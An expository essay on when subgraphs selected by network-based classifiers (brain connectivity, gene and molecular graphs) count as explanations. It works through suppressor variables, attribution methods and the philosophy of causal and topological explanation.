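# Interpretability of network-based classifiers: when a selected subgraph is an explanation and when it is only a correlate

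## What is a network-based classifier, and what does it select?

A network-based classifier is a statistical model that predicts a label from a graph, or from measured features that a graph links together. A graph is a set of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). The label may be a diagnosis, the later course of a cancer, or a property of a chemical compound. Many such classifiers also return a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and some of their edges, which their developers present as the basis of the decision. Researchers often want the subgraph more than the label, because they already know the diagnoses of the people in their data but not the biology behind them. In *Explainable Classification of Brain Networks via Contrast Subgraphs*, for example, Lanciano, Bonchi and Gionis (2020) hope that patterns in brain networks might suggest ways to improve patients' condition. Whether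 a subgraph can support such hopes depends first on how the method selects it.

### Graphs in brain imaging, genomics and chemistry

In brain imaging, the nodes are brain regions. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, giving a series of values for each region over the scan. Lanciano and colleagues took scans from ABIDE, a public collection of data on people with autism and typically developing people, and used a standard atlas to divide each brain into 116 regions. They computed the Pearson correlation between the series for every pair of regions and drew an edge wherever it exceeded a threshold, the 80th percentile of these correlations. Roughly 1,300 of the 6,670 possible pairs become edges. Such an edge is a statistical association between two signals, and the regions need not be connected by nerve fibres. The association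 can also be weak. Enns (2023) tried to replicate this work in a master's thesis, *Identifying Autism Spectrum Disorder in fMRI Brain Scans*, and found that the threshold was a correlation of around 0.2 in a couple of the networks.

Cancer researchers usually take their graph from a database instead of computing it from each patient's data. In *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021) used a catalogue of protein pairs shown to interact in laboratory experiments. They mapped gene activity from 969 breast cancer patients onto this network; 393 of the patients had developed distant metastases within five years. Matching genes to proteins and keeping the largest connected piece left 6,888 genes. Every patient has the same graph, and only the gene activity values on the nodes differ. The classifier predicts metastasis, and the accompanying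 method returns a separate subnetwork of influential genes for each patient.

A molecule is already a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The label might be whether the compound inhibits bacterial growth, an example from the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026).

The form a selected subgraph can take depends on whether nodes correspond across graphs. In brain networks, a given node is the same region in every person, so a researcher can name one set of regions and find it in everyone's brain. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023) uses the phrase "node identity awareness" for classification that respects this correspondence. Genes on a shared protein network also correspond. Molecules differ in size, and their atoms have no such correspondence, so no atom of caffeine is "the same" as a particular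 atom of aspirin. For molecules, the subgraph therefore has to be a pattern, such as a ring or a small group of atoms, that can occur anywhere in a molecule, and counting its occurrences takes a lot of computation. Methods that work for molecules can also run on brain networks, but they discard the names of the regions, which Lanciano and colleagues call "a fatal loss of information".

### From a graph to a label

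Developers train a classifier on graphs with known labels and then apply it to others. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples not used to build the model. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers also use AUC to evaluate subgraphs. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, use it for the probability that a truly important edge scores higher than an unimportant one. Computing this AUC requires knowing which edges are important, and a classifier that predicts labels well may still score edges poorly.

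The simplest classifiers treat the edges, or the gene activities, as a plain list of features. A graph neural network (GNN) works on the graph itself, through message passing. For example, hydrogen cyanide is a chain of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, and each node can start with its atomic number (1, 6 and 7). In one round of message passing, every node combines its neighbours' values with its own. If the rule is addition, hydrogen becomes 1 + 6 = 7, carbon becomes 6 + 1 + 7 = 14, and nitrogen becomes 7 + 6 = 13. A "readout" then combines the three values into one for the whole molecule (their sum is 34), and a final step turns this into a label. In a working GNN, each node has a list of numbers, and training adjusts the weights used to combine them. The readout must be symmetric, such as a sum or a mean, because the prediction should not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed.

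A second round raises hydrogen's value to 7 + 14 = 21, which now includes a contribution from nitrogen, although no bond connects the two. Bahi gives the general rule that after *k* rounds a node has taken in information from everything within *k* steps. A large value at the hydrogen node may therefore come more from the nitrogen than from the hydrogen, which is one reason nobody can identify the important atoms directly from a trained GNN.

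### The selection problem

Most methods for selecting a subgraph are attempts, exact or approximate, at one optimisation problem. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a subgraph *S* and a label *Y* with discrete values,

$$I(S;Y)=\sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\,\log\frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}.$$

The quantity is zero when subgraph and label are independent. With two equally common labels, and logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of one bit when the subgraph settles the label completely. Cai and colleagues state the problem for a graph *G* as

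$$\max_{S\subseteq G} I(S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|\le K\ \text{ or }\ I(S;G)\le\gamma .$$

The objective is to find the part of the graph that is most informative about the label, while keeping it below a size *K*, or below a limit γ on how much of the original graph it preserves. Without a limit, the entire graph would always be an optimal answer, because no part of it can be more informative about the label than the whole. *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (2020) builds the limit into the objective by maximising *I*(*Y*;*S*) − β*I*(*G*;*S*). The first term favours subgraphs that retain information about the label, the second penalises them for retaining other information, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) uses the same two terms for graphs that change over time.

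Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for graphs of realistic size. A brain network of 116 regions contains more than 10<sup>18</sup> different sets of 15 regions, and the mutual information of each would have to be estimated from a few hundred scans at best. A common way to avoid this search is to replace the yes-or-no choice of whether an edge belongs to *S* with a number between 0 and 1, which training can adjust smoothly.

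This objective depends only on the joint probabilities of subgraphs and labels, not on what causes what. It also has no direction, because *I*(*S*;*Y*) equals *I*(*Y*;*S*). Suppose that two edges are each present in every patient and in no one else, but only one of them helps to cause the disorder. Both have the same mutual information with the diagnosis, so if the budget allows only one edge, the choice between them is arbitrary. The objective can also miss a cause, because an edge present in every patient and every healthy person has zero mutual information with the diagnosis, even if the disorder could not arise without it.

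The objective also omits the classifier's inner workings. *Y* is the label in the data, and no term refers to the model that predicts it, so the optimal *S* would be the same for two classifiers that reached their decisions through different edges. Replacing *Y* with a classifier's output brings the question closer to the model, but the result is still an association between a subgraph and an output, and it doesn't include the computation that connects them.

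A selection is predictive if nodes or edges are chosen because together they predict the label well. It would be explanatory if they were chosen because they produce the outcome or the classifier's decision. Scientific papers do not always distinguish the two, though some include a warning. *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data* (2016), a study of autism, calls a connection "discriminative" if its value helps to diagnose the condition, and adds that predictive models are no substitute for tests of individual edges.

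### Routes to a subgraph

Sparse linear models give every edge or gene a weight and penalise the weights so heavily that most become zero. The edges or genes with nonzero weights form the selected subgraph. A greedy search grows a set of genes across a protein network, adding at each step the neighbour that most improves the prediction. Jahid and Ruan (2012), in *A Steiner tree-based method for biomarker discovery and classification in breast cancer*, start with genes whose activity differs between patient groups and look for a small number of further genes that connect them into one piece. Other researchers use a neural network that permits connections only where a database places a gene in a known pathway, so that the internal units correspond to named pathways.

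Unlike the other approaches, post-hoc explainers start from the decisions of a classifier that is already trained and pick out a subgraph. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are well-known examples. The method of Chereda and colleagues is also post-hoc, and works backwards through the neural network, layer by layer, to divide the whole output score among the genes. A self-explaining GNN combines selection and prediction in one model. One part scores the edges, another predicts the label from the graph with its edges weighted by those scores, and the two parts are trained together.

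### Contrast subgraphs

Contrast subgraphs need no neural network, and every step of the selection is open to inspection. A contrast subgraph is a set of nodes with many edges among them in one group of graphs and few in the other. Lanciano and colleagues first compress each group into a summary graph, in which the weight *w*(*u*,*v*) is the fraction of people who have an edge between regions *u* and *v*. For groups *A* and *B* they then look for the node set *S* that maximises

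$$\delta(S)=\sum_{u,v\in S}\left(w^{A}(u,v)-w^{B}(u,v)-\alpha\right),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the set and α is a charge that every pair must pay.

A small example from the paper shows the effect of α. Three nodes are all linked to one another in group *A* but not in group *B*. With α = 0.8, each of the three pairs contributes 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. A fourth node would add two more pairs that contribute 0.2 each, and one pair that has an edge in both groups and so contributes −0.8. The total would fall to 0.2, so the smaller set is selected. With α = 0.5, the three nodes score 1.5 and the four nodes score 2, so the larger set is selected. The analyst's choice of α therefore determines how large the "altered" part of the network appears to be, even with the same data.

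In a test of the method on 49 children with autism and 52 typically developing children, each region had nearly the same number of connections in both groups, and the differences in individual edges were close to zero. A contrast subgraph adds up many such small differences. One contrast subgraph consists of 15 regions, and its rule is that a child with more than 62 edges among these regions probably has autism. Fifteen regions form 105 pairs, so the rule requires edges in about 59% of them, compared with about 20% in the whole network. The denser connections in autism ran between the striatum and the limbic cortex, consistent with earlier findings.

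With two features per person taken from such subgraphs, Lanciano and colleagues reported an accuracy of 86% for the children and between 63% and 65% for a larger group of 838 males. Enns could not reproduce these results, getting 73.5% and 65.6% for the children with two versions of the method. The published code did not cover the classification step, so Enns tested one possible reason for the gap by selecting the subgraph from all the brains before splitting them into training and test sets. That easily gave 79%. Enns rightly calls this procedure invalid, because the subgraph has already been fitted to chance features of the test brains. The result shows how much selecting a subgraph outside the training data can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy, though it does not prove that the original study made this mistake.

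*Contrast subgraphs allow comparing homogeneous and heterogeneous networks derived from omics data* (Lanciano, Savino and colleagues, 2023) later applied the method to gene networks to compare subtypes of breast cancer. *Contrast subgraphs catch patterns of altered functional connectivity in autism spectrum disorder* (Lanciano, Petri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the selection on many balanced resamples and kept the sets of regions that recurred more often than expected by chance. It reports accuracies of 80% for children and 68% for adolescents, but these are not held-out figures, because the boundary between the groups was fitted on the whole dataset. In the children with autism, the denser connections this time lay within the occipital cortex and between the left precuneus and the superior parietal gyrus. The change of regions is hard to interpret because the new sample was much smaller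 (32 children, all male) and the networks were built differently.

Enns also objects to selecting a set of regions because it includes every edge among them, even edges that hardly differ between the groups, and counts them all equally. The alternative in the thesis keeps only the individual edges with the largest differences in each direction, together with a measure of overall similarity to each group. The two methods predict diagnoses with similar accuracy, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either the first method's dense group of brain regions or the second's scattered list of connections as a description of what is different in autism.

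## What must a selected subgraph do to count as an explanation?

A picture of a brain or protein network with some edges highlighted can represent three different claims. The association claim is that the highlighted subgraph is associated with the outcome in the population the researchers sampled. The classifier claim is that the model's decision depends on the subgraph. The mechanism claim is that the subgraph represents something that helps produce the outcome. These claims are easy to confuse because the same picture can represent all three.

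Each claim needs different evidence. Supporting the association claim requires finding the same relation in people whose data were not used to select the subgraph. The classifier claim can be tested on the classifier alone, by changing the subgraph in the input and seeing whether the output changes, or by reading the dependence directly off a model simple enough to inspect. The mechanism claim requires changing what the subgraph represents in patients, animals or cells, or finding a natural situation that comes close to such an experiment.

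### One example of all three claims

Suppose a study follows 200 breast cancer patients, half of whom develop metastases. Gene D helps tumours spread. It is active in 90 of the 100 tumours that spread and in 10 of the 100 that do not. D also switches on a neighbouring gene, E, so E is active in exactly the same patients, but E has no effect on spreading. A sparse classifier needs only one of the two genes and happens to keep E. It predicts metastasis whenever E is active and is right for 180 of the 200 patients.

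The association claim is true of both genes. The classifier claim is true only of E, since changing D's value in the input changes no prediction. The mechanism claim is true only of D. A drug that blocked E would leave the tumours as dangerous as before, but the classifier would now predict that none of the 200 patients will develop metastases. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem, because E will match D in new, untreated patients too. A classifier can even depend on a suppressor, a feature that has no association with the outcome on its own but helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

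In the autism study by Lanciano and colleagues, the rule counts the edges among 15 brain regions, so the classifier claim is true by construction. The strength of the association claim depends on how accurately the rule classifies new children. The study contains no experiment that could test the mechanism claim.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, draws a related distinction between explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling, which uses a model or algorithm to predict new observations. An explanatory study starts from a theory that one thing causes another. The researchers choose measurable variables *X* and *Y* to represent the two things, and fit a function *f* to represent the causal relation. In brain imaging, the theory might concern communication between two regions, while the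 measured variable is a correlation between blood oxygen signals. Predictive modelling has no such theory to match, and *f* is good if it predicts *Y* accurately for new cases.

Researchers choose variables for an explanatory model by their role in the causal theory. For a predictive model, they consider how strongly a variable is associated with the outcome, how good the data are, and whether its value is available at the time of prediction. In Shmueli's wine example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality but is no use for predicting it while the grapes are still on the vine.

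Predictive criteria can also favour leaving out a real cause. Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error}=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\text{Bias}^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat f).$$

The first part is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and the last part comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling aims for low bias. Predictive modelling aims for a low total, and including another cause lowers the bias but adds a coefficient to estimate. Shmueli quotes a general condition for when the smaller model wins. With two causes, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, dropping the second gives better predictions on average if

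$$\sigma^2>\beta^2\,n\,(1-r^2),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β the true effect of the second cause, *n* the number of patients and *r* the correlation between the two causes. Take 100 patients, a noise variance of 1, a correlation of 0.95 and a true effect of 0.3. The right-hand side is about 0.88, so the model without the second cause predicts better. With 1,000 patients it is about 8.8, and the same cause is worth including. Small samples and highly correlated features are common in brain imaging and genomics, so the absence of an edge or gene from a predictive subgraph is weak evidence that it plays no part in the disease.

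Shmueli sees scientific value in prediction. A model has some degree of both explanatory power and predictive accuracy, and predictive models can suggest causal hypotheses, especially in fields like bioinformatics that have a lot of data and little theory. Shmueli also observes that even social scientists who test causal theories mostly fit models of association to observational data and rely on the theory to justify a causal interpretation. A network classifier usually lacks such a theory. A protein database records which proteins interact, but it does not explain which interactions make a tumour spread.

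### Interventions and parts of mechanisms

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) proposes that *X* causally explains *Y* only if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is a change to *X* that affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because forcing the needle down does not bring a storm. *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms* (Kostić and Khalifa, 2022) describes the underlying idea as an ability to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

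By this test, E explains the prediction but not the metastasis, because changing E's value in the input changes the prediction, while changing E's activity in the patient does not change the course of the cancer. Anyone who calls a subgraph "the explanation" therefore has to say what it explains. Craver (2016) argues in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* that, for network models generally, the question of whether they explain has no answer until someone specifies what they are supposed to explain.

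Woodward's test accepts any kind of cause, including causes outside the system, such as a toxin or an infection. Scientists who highlight a subgraph often mean something more specific, that it is part of the mechanism. Craver proposed a test for this in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states it briefly. A component must be a part of the whole, intervening on the component must change what the whole does, and intervening on the whole must change the component. For example, to show that a brain region is part of the mechanism for remembering a route, an experimenter would disturb the region and look for worse recall, and would also ask people to recall the route and look for a change in the region. The heart fails this test because, although stopping it ends all recall, recalling a route makes no particular difference to it. A region that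 becomes active during recall also fails if disturbing it doesn't make recall worse.

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued in 2017 that nobody can perform the interventions the test requires, because the part belongs to the whole and the two cannot change independently. Craver, Glennan and Povich defended the idea and revised the test in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), but Baumgartner and Casini reject the revised version as well in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. This dispute is about what such experiments establish, and it gives no reason to accept a subgraph without them. Comparing brain scans from people with and without a diagnosis performs neither half of the test, since nobody has intervened on the brain or the disorder.

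### Can a pattern of connections explain?

Craver's 2016 paper applies this mechanistic standard to networks, arguing that a network model explains only if its nodes stand for real working parts and its edges for causal links between them. According to Kostić and Khalifa, Craver's main targets are functional connectivity models, in which the edges are correlations between brain signals. The nodes in these models are often just "conveniently measurable units of brain tissue", and the edges need not represent nerve fibres, causal influence or communication. Kostić and Khalifa compare such nodes to one-centimetre cubes of a car, which are not parts of its mechanism in the way that pistons and gears are. For Craver, a functional network can be good evidence about how the brain is organised without explaining what the brain does.

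Other philosophers think that a pattern of connections can explain by itself. Huneman (2010), in *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences*, describes explanations that derive a system's behaviour from the shape of its network and ignore its particular causal processes. One example is a food web in which two hub species have links to many others and 464 species have few links. If species die out at random, an extinction is 232 times more likely to hit one of the weakly connected species than one of the hubs, so most extinctions leave the web largely intact. The explanation depends on the number and arrangement of the links, not on whether a given link stands for predation, parasitism or competition.

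Kostić's *Topological Explanations* gives a more exact account. A system's topological property explains one of its empirical properties if the empirical property would have been different had the topological one been different, and if citing the topological property answers the question at hand. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is a standard example. It is a small-world network, with dense local clusters but few steps between any two neurons, and information would spread through it less efficiently if its wiring were regular or random. Kostić and Khalifa accept that this explanation is also mechanistic, because the nodes are neurons and the edges are physical connections between them.

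Kostić and Khalifa take their example of a topological explanation that is not mechanistic from the macaque cortex. Some pairs of areas there have correlated activity although they are anatomically connected only through a third area. Yusuke Adachi and colleagues simulated thousands of random networks to find what determines how much these indirect routes contribute to the correlations. The frequency of connected triplets of areas in the whole anatomical network explained this best, ahead of properties such as clustering and modularity. Kostić and Khalifa argue that this frequency cannot be a mechanism in the usual sense, because it includes triplets that have no causal connection to the pairs in question.

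The example depends partly on causal knowledge. The simulations show that two quantities vary together, which is consistent with either one explaining the other. To settle the direction, Kostić and Khalifa add the principle that anatomical connections more plausibly explain correlations than the reverse. A subgraph that predicts a diagnosis needs a similar principle, but a suitable one is harder to find. Differences in the brain may contribute to a disorder, but living with the disorder or taking medication for it may also change the brain.

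### The case of a correlation edge

Suppose that one of the correlation edges in the autism networks is much more common in children with autism. On Craver's account, the edge cannot explain the disorder. The two regions it connects may be genuine parts of the brain's machinery, but they need not interact. If a third region accounts for a fifth of the variance in each signal, and the signals are otherwise unrelated, their correlation will be 0.2. Enns found a threshold of about 0.2 in a couple of the networks, so a common source this modest could be enough to create an edge.

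Woodward's test is also awkward to apply here because nobody can intervene on a correlation directly. An experimenter could stimulate one of the regions, cut fibres, or alter the input from the third region, but each of these would change more than the correlation. If the symptoms then eased, the likely explanation would be the change in activity or wiring, and the correlation would be a sign of that change.

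Defenders of topological explanation disagree about such edges. Kostić and Khalifa are willing to side with Craver. They suggest an extra condition, that the nodes must represent real entities or activities and the edges real interactions. Under this condition, a pattern of correlations can be what needs explaining, as in the macaque study, but it cannot serve as an explanation. Writing alone, Kostić defends what he calls "ambitious autonomism", the view that some correlation networks are explanatory. His example is a study of people with epilepsy who were starting or tapering off a drug. The average strength of the correlations across the brain fell in patients who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić takes this and related work to suggest that excessive synchronisation explains seizures.

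That conclusion goes further than the epilepsy study can support. A drug that made neurons less excitable might reduce both the seizures and the correlations, without either affecting the other. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the synchronisation by some other means and see whether the seizures changed too. Even if Kostić is right, an average over the whole network explains the seizures, and many different sets of edges could produce the same average. The argument therefore gives no reason to treat the edges a classifier selects as more explanatory than the others.

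The autism rule is a better candidate for a topological explanation, because the number of edges among 15 regions is a property of a pattern. It would still need to support the counterfactual that if those regions had 62 or fewer edges among them, this child would not have had autism. The classifier supports only the counterfactual that its own output would have been different.

Molecules and protein networks come closer to Craver's standard, because their edges stand for chemical bonds or observed interactions. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, argues that the boundary between the two is not clear cut. According to Kostić's account of this work, a network's shape can be a causal property when its edges represent causal interactions, as they do in metabolic pathways. Realistic nodes and edges are not enough, though. In the tumour example, D and E are real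 genes and D switches E on, but a subgraph containing both would include a gene that does nothing to spread the cancer.

### Opacity and the link to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that what we can understand from a neural network is limited chiefly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the difficulty of following its calculations. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is easy to follow but still has this problem. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. By itself, the model shows only how mild individual preferences could segregate a city. Showing that they actually did so requires evidence about why people move, and researchers obtained some limited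 evidence of this kind only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque but have very different links to the world. The first identifies melanoma from photographs. Its link is strong because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because screening is so routine that having the tests is uninformative. Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The third classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Although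 the predictions were accurate, the link was very weak, because the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with that theory.

Sullivan later argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that scientific machine learning models function as highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, prefers to compare them to phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without representing what produces them. On that comparison, a selected subgraph is most naturally read as a summary of a regularity, which supports only the association claim.

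It follows from Sullivan's argument that a method that correctly reports which edges a classifier uses makes the classifier less opaque but adds no evidence that those edges are related to the disease. Opacity still matters more for networks than the melanoma case suggests. Doctors can rely on what is known about the appearance of moles without knowing which pixels the classifier uses. With a brain network, the relevant evidence is likely to concern particular regions and connections, and researchers cannot look for it until they know which ones the classifier depends on. Sullivan partly allows for this, noting that methods that highlight the influential areas of an image can expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

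## Why can a predictive edge have nothing to do with the outcome?

A suppressor has no association with the label, unlike the snow in the background of the photographs, which is associated with wolves. More data and better training do not remove suppressors, because the best possible classifier needs them to cancel noise in other edges. Other predictive edges do differ between patients and healthy people, but for reasons unrelated to the cause of the disorder, such as head movement in the scanner.

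### A suppressor in numbers

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a classification problem with two features, which can stand for two edges in a brain network. Let *Z* be +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, with equal numbers of each. The strengths of the two edges, in arbitrary units, are

$$X_1 = Z + H_1,\qquad X_2 = H_2 .$$

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. The noise might come from drowsiness, if drowsiness strengthened both edges and were equally common in the two groups. *X*₁ is 2 units higher in patients on average. *X*₂ has the same distribution in both groups, so guessing the diagnosis from *X*₂ alone would be right half the time.

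A classifier that uses only *X*₁ predicts "patient" when *X*₁ is above zero. It is right with probability Φ(1/√0.8), or about 87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *X*₂ can improve on this because it carries information about *H*₁. The covariance of the two noise terms is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.506, so the best estimate of *H*₁ is *X*₂ multiplied by 0.506/0.5 ≈ 1.012. Subtracting this estimate from *X*₁ gives

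$$X_1 - 1.012\,X_2 = Z + (H_1 - 1.012\,H_2).$$

The noise that remains has a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, and accuracy rises to Φ(1/√0.288), about 97%. No other rule based on these two edges does better. Only the ratio of the weights affects the decisions, so we can scale them to make their squares add up to 1. This gives *w* = (0.70, −0.71), where the edge unrelated to the diagnosis has a weight slightly larger in magnitude.

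Suppose a patient has *H*₁ = −1.2 and therefore *X*₁ = −0.2. Using *X*₁ alone, the classifier would label the patient healthy. But if *X*₂ is −1, the noise probably lowered both edge values, and the corrected value is −0.2 + 1.012 ≈ 0.81, which gives the right diagnosis.

The objective described earlier, selecting the few edges most informative about the label, strongly favours this suppressor. If the budget is two edges and a third edge, *X*₃, has noise independent of the others, *X*₃ would have to be 93% accurate by itself to add as much to *X*₁ as *X*₂ does. The imbalance in the weights can also be much larger. In an example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), the best classifier gives the unrelated measurement twice the weight of the informative one.

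### Turning weights into associations

The 2013 paper offers a remedy for linear classifiers. It calls a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the label. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in the measurements, which is what a neuroscientist usually wants to know. For a classifier with a single output, the conversion is

$$a = \Sigma\, w ,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the edges across people. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which rescales every entry equally.) Each entry of *a* is the covariance between one edge and the classifier's output. In the example, *Z* adds 1 to the variance of *X*₁, so

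$$a=\begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 0.506\\ 0.506 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.703\\ -0.711\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.905\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry is exactly zero before rounding, because the best classifier subtracts just enough of *X*₂ that its output does not vary with *X*₂.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. Across 100 datasets, the raw weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern, and a sparse penalty raised this to 0.65. The converted weights reached at least 0.96. One group of channels without any signal had large weights in every type of classifier, and these weights were so stable from one dataset to the next that repeating the study would not have revealed that the channels contained no signal.

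For ordinary least-squares classifiers, though, *a* is proportional to the covariance between each edge and the label, which a researcher could calculate one edge at a time without training a classifier. The classifier predicts better by combining edges, but after conversion it reveals no more about individual edges than a simple comparison of the groups would. The conversion also depends on how well the classifier works. If noise remains in the output, edges that contain the same noise will show up in *a*.

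In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026) applied the conversion to a classifier that distinguished children with dyslexia from typical readers. They used scans of 77 children and adolescents and networks of 218 brain regions. Before training, they kept only edges that differed between the groups when tested individually, which probably excluded most suppressors. Each participant did two visual tasks in the scanner, and the edges that the method consistently selected for one task did not overlap with those for the other. Even edges with a genuine association may therefore reflect how the groups responded to a particular task rather than a lasting difference in their brains.

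### Which methods give importance to suppressors?

Haufe and colleagues define the statistical association property as a minimum requirement for methods that score features by importance. A method has this property if a statistically significant nonzero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the outcome. Their 2026 paper lists popular methods that lack it, based partly on formulas from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The table shows these methods applied to the two-edge classifier.

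| Method | What it measures | Result for *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the feature | −0.71, the weight itself |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient added up along a path from a baseline input | Nonzero unless *X*₂ equals its baseline |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | The share of the output passed back to the feature through the layers | Based on the weight, so generally nonzero |
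| LIME | The feature's weight in a simple model fitted around one input | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Shapley values and SHAP | The average change in output when the feature joins sets of other features | −0.71 × *X*₂ in the common version |
| Permutation importance | The loss of performance after shuffling the feature among people | Accuracy falls from 97% to 81% |
| Pixel flipping | The loss of performance after removing the feature | Accuracy falls from 97% to 87% |
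| Partial dependence plot | The average output at each value of the feature | A line with slope −0.71 |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change in the input that reverses the decision | *X*₂ changes about as much as *X*₁ |

The method that Chereda and colleagues used to find influential genes in breast cancer is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Shapley values can give importance to a suppressor, depending on how the analyst defines the value of a set of features, but one definition based on explained variance gives *X*₂ zero. The conversion *a* = Σ*w* also passes, as do two methods that average the output over people who have a given value of the feature. All four use the correlations between features in the data, whereas most of the methods in the table use only the model or treat the features as independent.

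Developers often recommend sparse linear models and other simple classifiers as interpretable alternatives to neural networks. The two-edge classifier is already simple, and anyone can read off its weights, but what those weights mean depends on the data. If the noise terms were independent, a large weight on *X*₂ would indicate that *X*₂ had its own information about the diagnosis. A sparsity penalty doesn't help much, because it removes features that contribute little to prediction, and *X*₂ contributes a lot. A penalty strong enough to drop *X*₂ would lower accuracy by ten percentage points, so researchers who tune the penalty for accuracy would not choose it. Sparsity does leave fewer edges to investigate, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge.

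### Is it enough to test edges one at a time?

Testing each edge separately against the diagnosis would eliminate suppressors, but it would also miss edges that matter only in combination. Suppose a disorder occurs when exactly one of two edges is present, and each edge is present in half the population, independently of the other. Each edge alone is then unrelated to the disorder, but together they determine it completely. A method with the statistical association property could not highlight either edge, even if both were causes. Martin and Haufe (2026) conclude in *cc-Shapley* that single-feature tests are not sufficient.

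Martin and Haufe explain suppression in terms of colliders. A collider is a variable with two causes, and taking its value into account makes those causes associated. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. If the reading is 130 after 20 grams of carbohydrate, diabetes is very likely, because a healthy person would have about 93 and a person with diabetes about 133. If the reading is 130 after 110 grams, diabetes is very unlikely, because a healthy person would have about 129. For a given glucose reading, a classifier therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes as carbohydrate intake goes up, and Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective.

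Their alternative calculates how important a feature would be if an experimenter set the other features instead of observing them. Carbohydrate intake then has no importance for diabetes, but combinations such as the two-edge disorder can still be important. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. In the diabetes example, the causes are already known, since breakfast raises glucose and does not cure diabetes. Brain researchers seldom have such a diagram for hundreds of regions, and many select a subgraph because they hope to learn part of the diagram.

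### What the weights describe correctly

A defender of these methods can reply that the classifier does depend on *X*₂, since changing its value in the input can reverse a prediction, and so the weight on *X*₂ is not an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the target. Here both edges influence the model, but only *X*₁ is statistically related to the target. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that there are two legitimate ways to calculate Shapley values and that the choice should depend on the application.

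This reply is valid for the classifier claim, because an explanation without *X*₂ would be incomplete for someone checking what a hospital's software responds to. It doesn't support the mechanism claim or the association claim, which is false of *X*₂ because a suppressor doesn't correlate with the disorder. The problem arises when a paper supports only the classifier claim but discusses the highlighted regions as though it had supported all three.

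Even the claim that a classifier's decision depends on an edge may hold only for edits to the input, not for changes in the patient. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, and the best classifier adds the two features to recover *Y* perfectly. Changing *X*₂ alone in the data file changes the output. Changing *X*₂ in the world also changes *X*₁ by the opposite amount, so the output stays the same. The classifier uses *X*₂ only to cancel its contribution to *X*₁.

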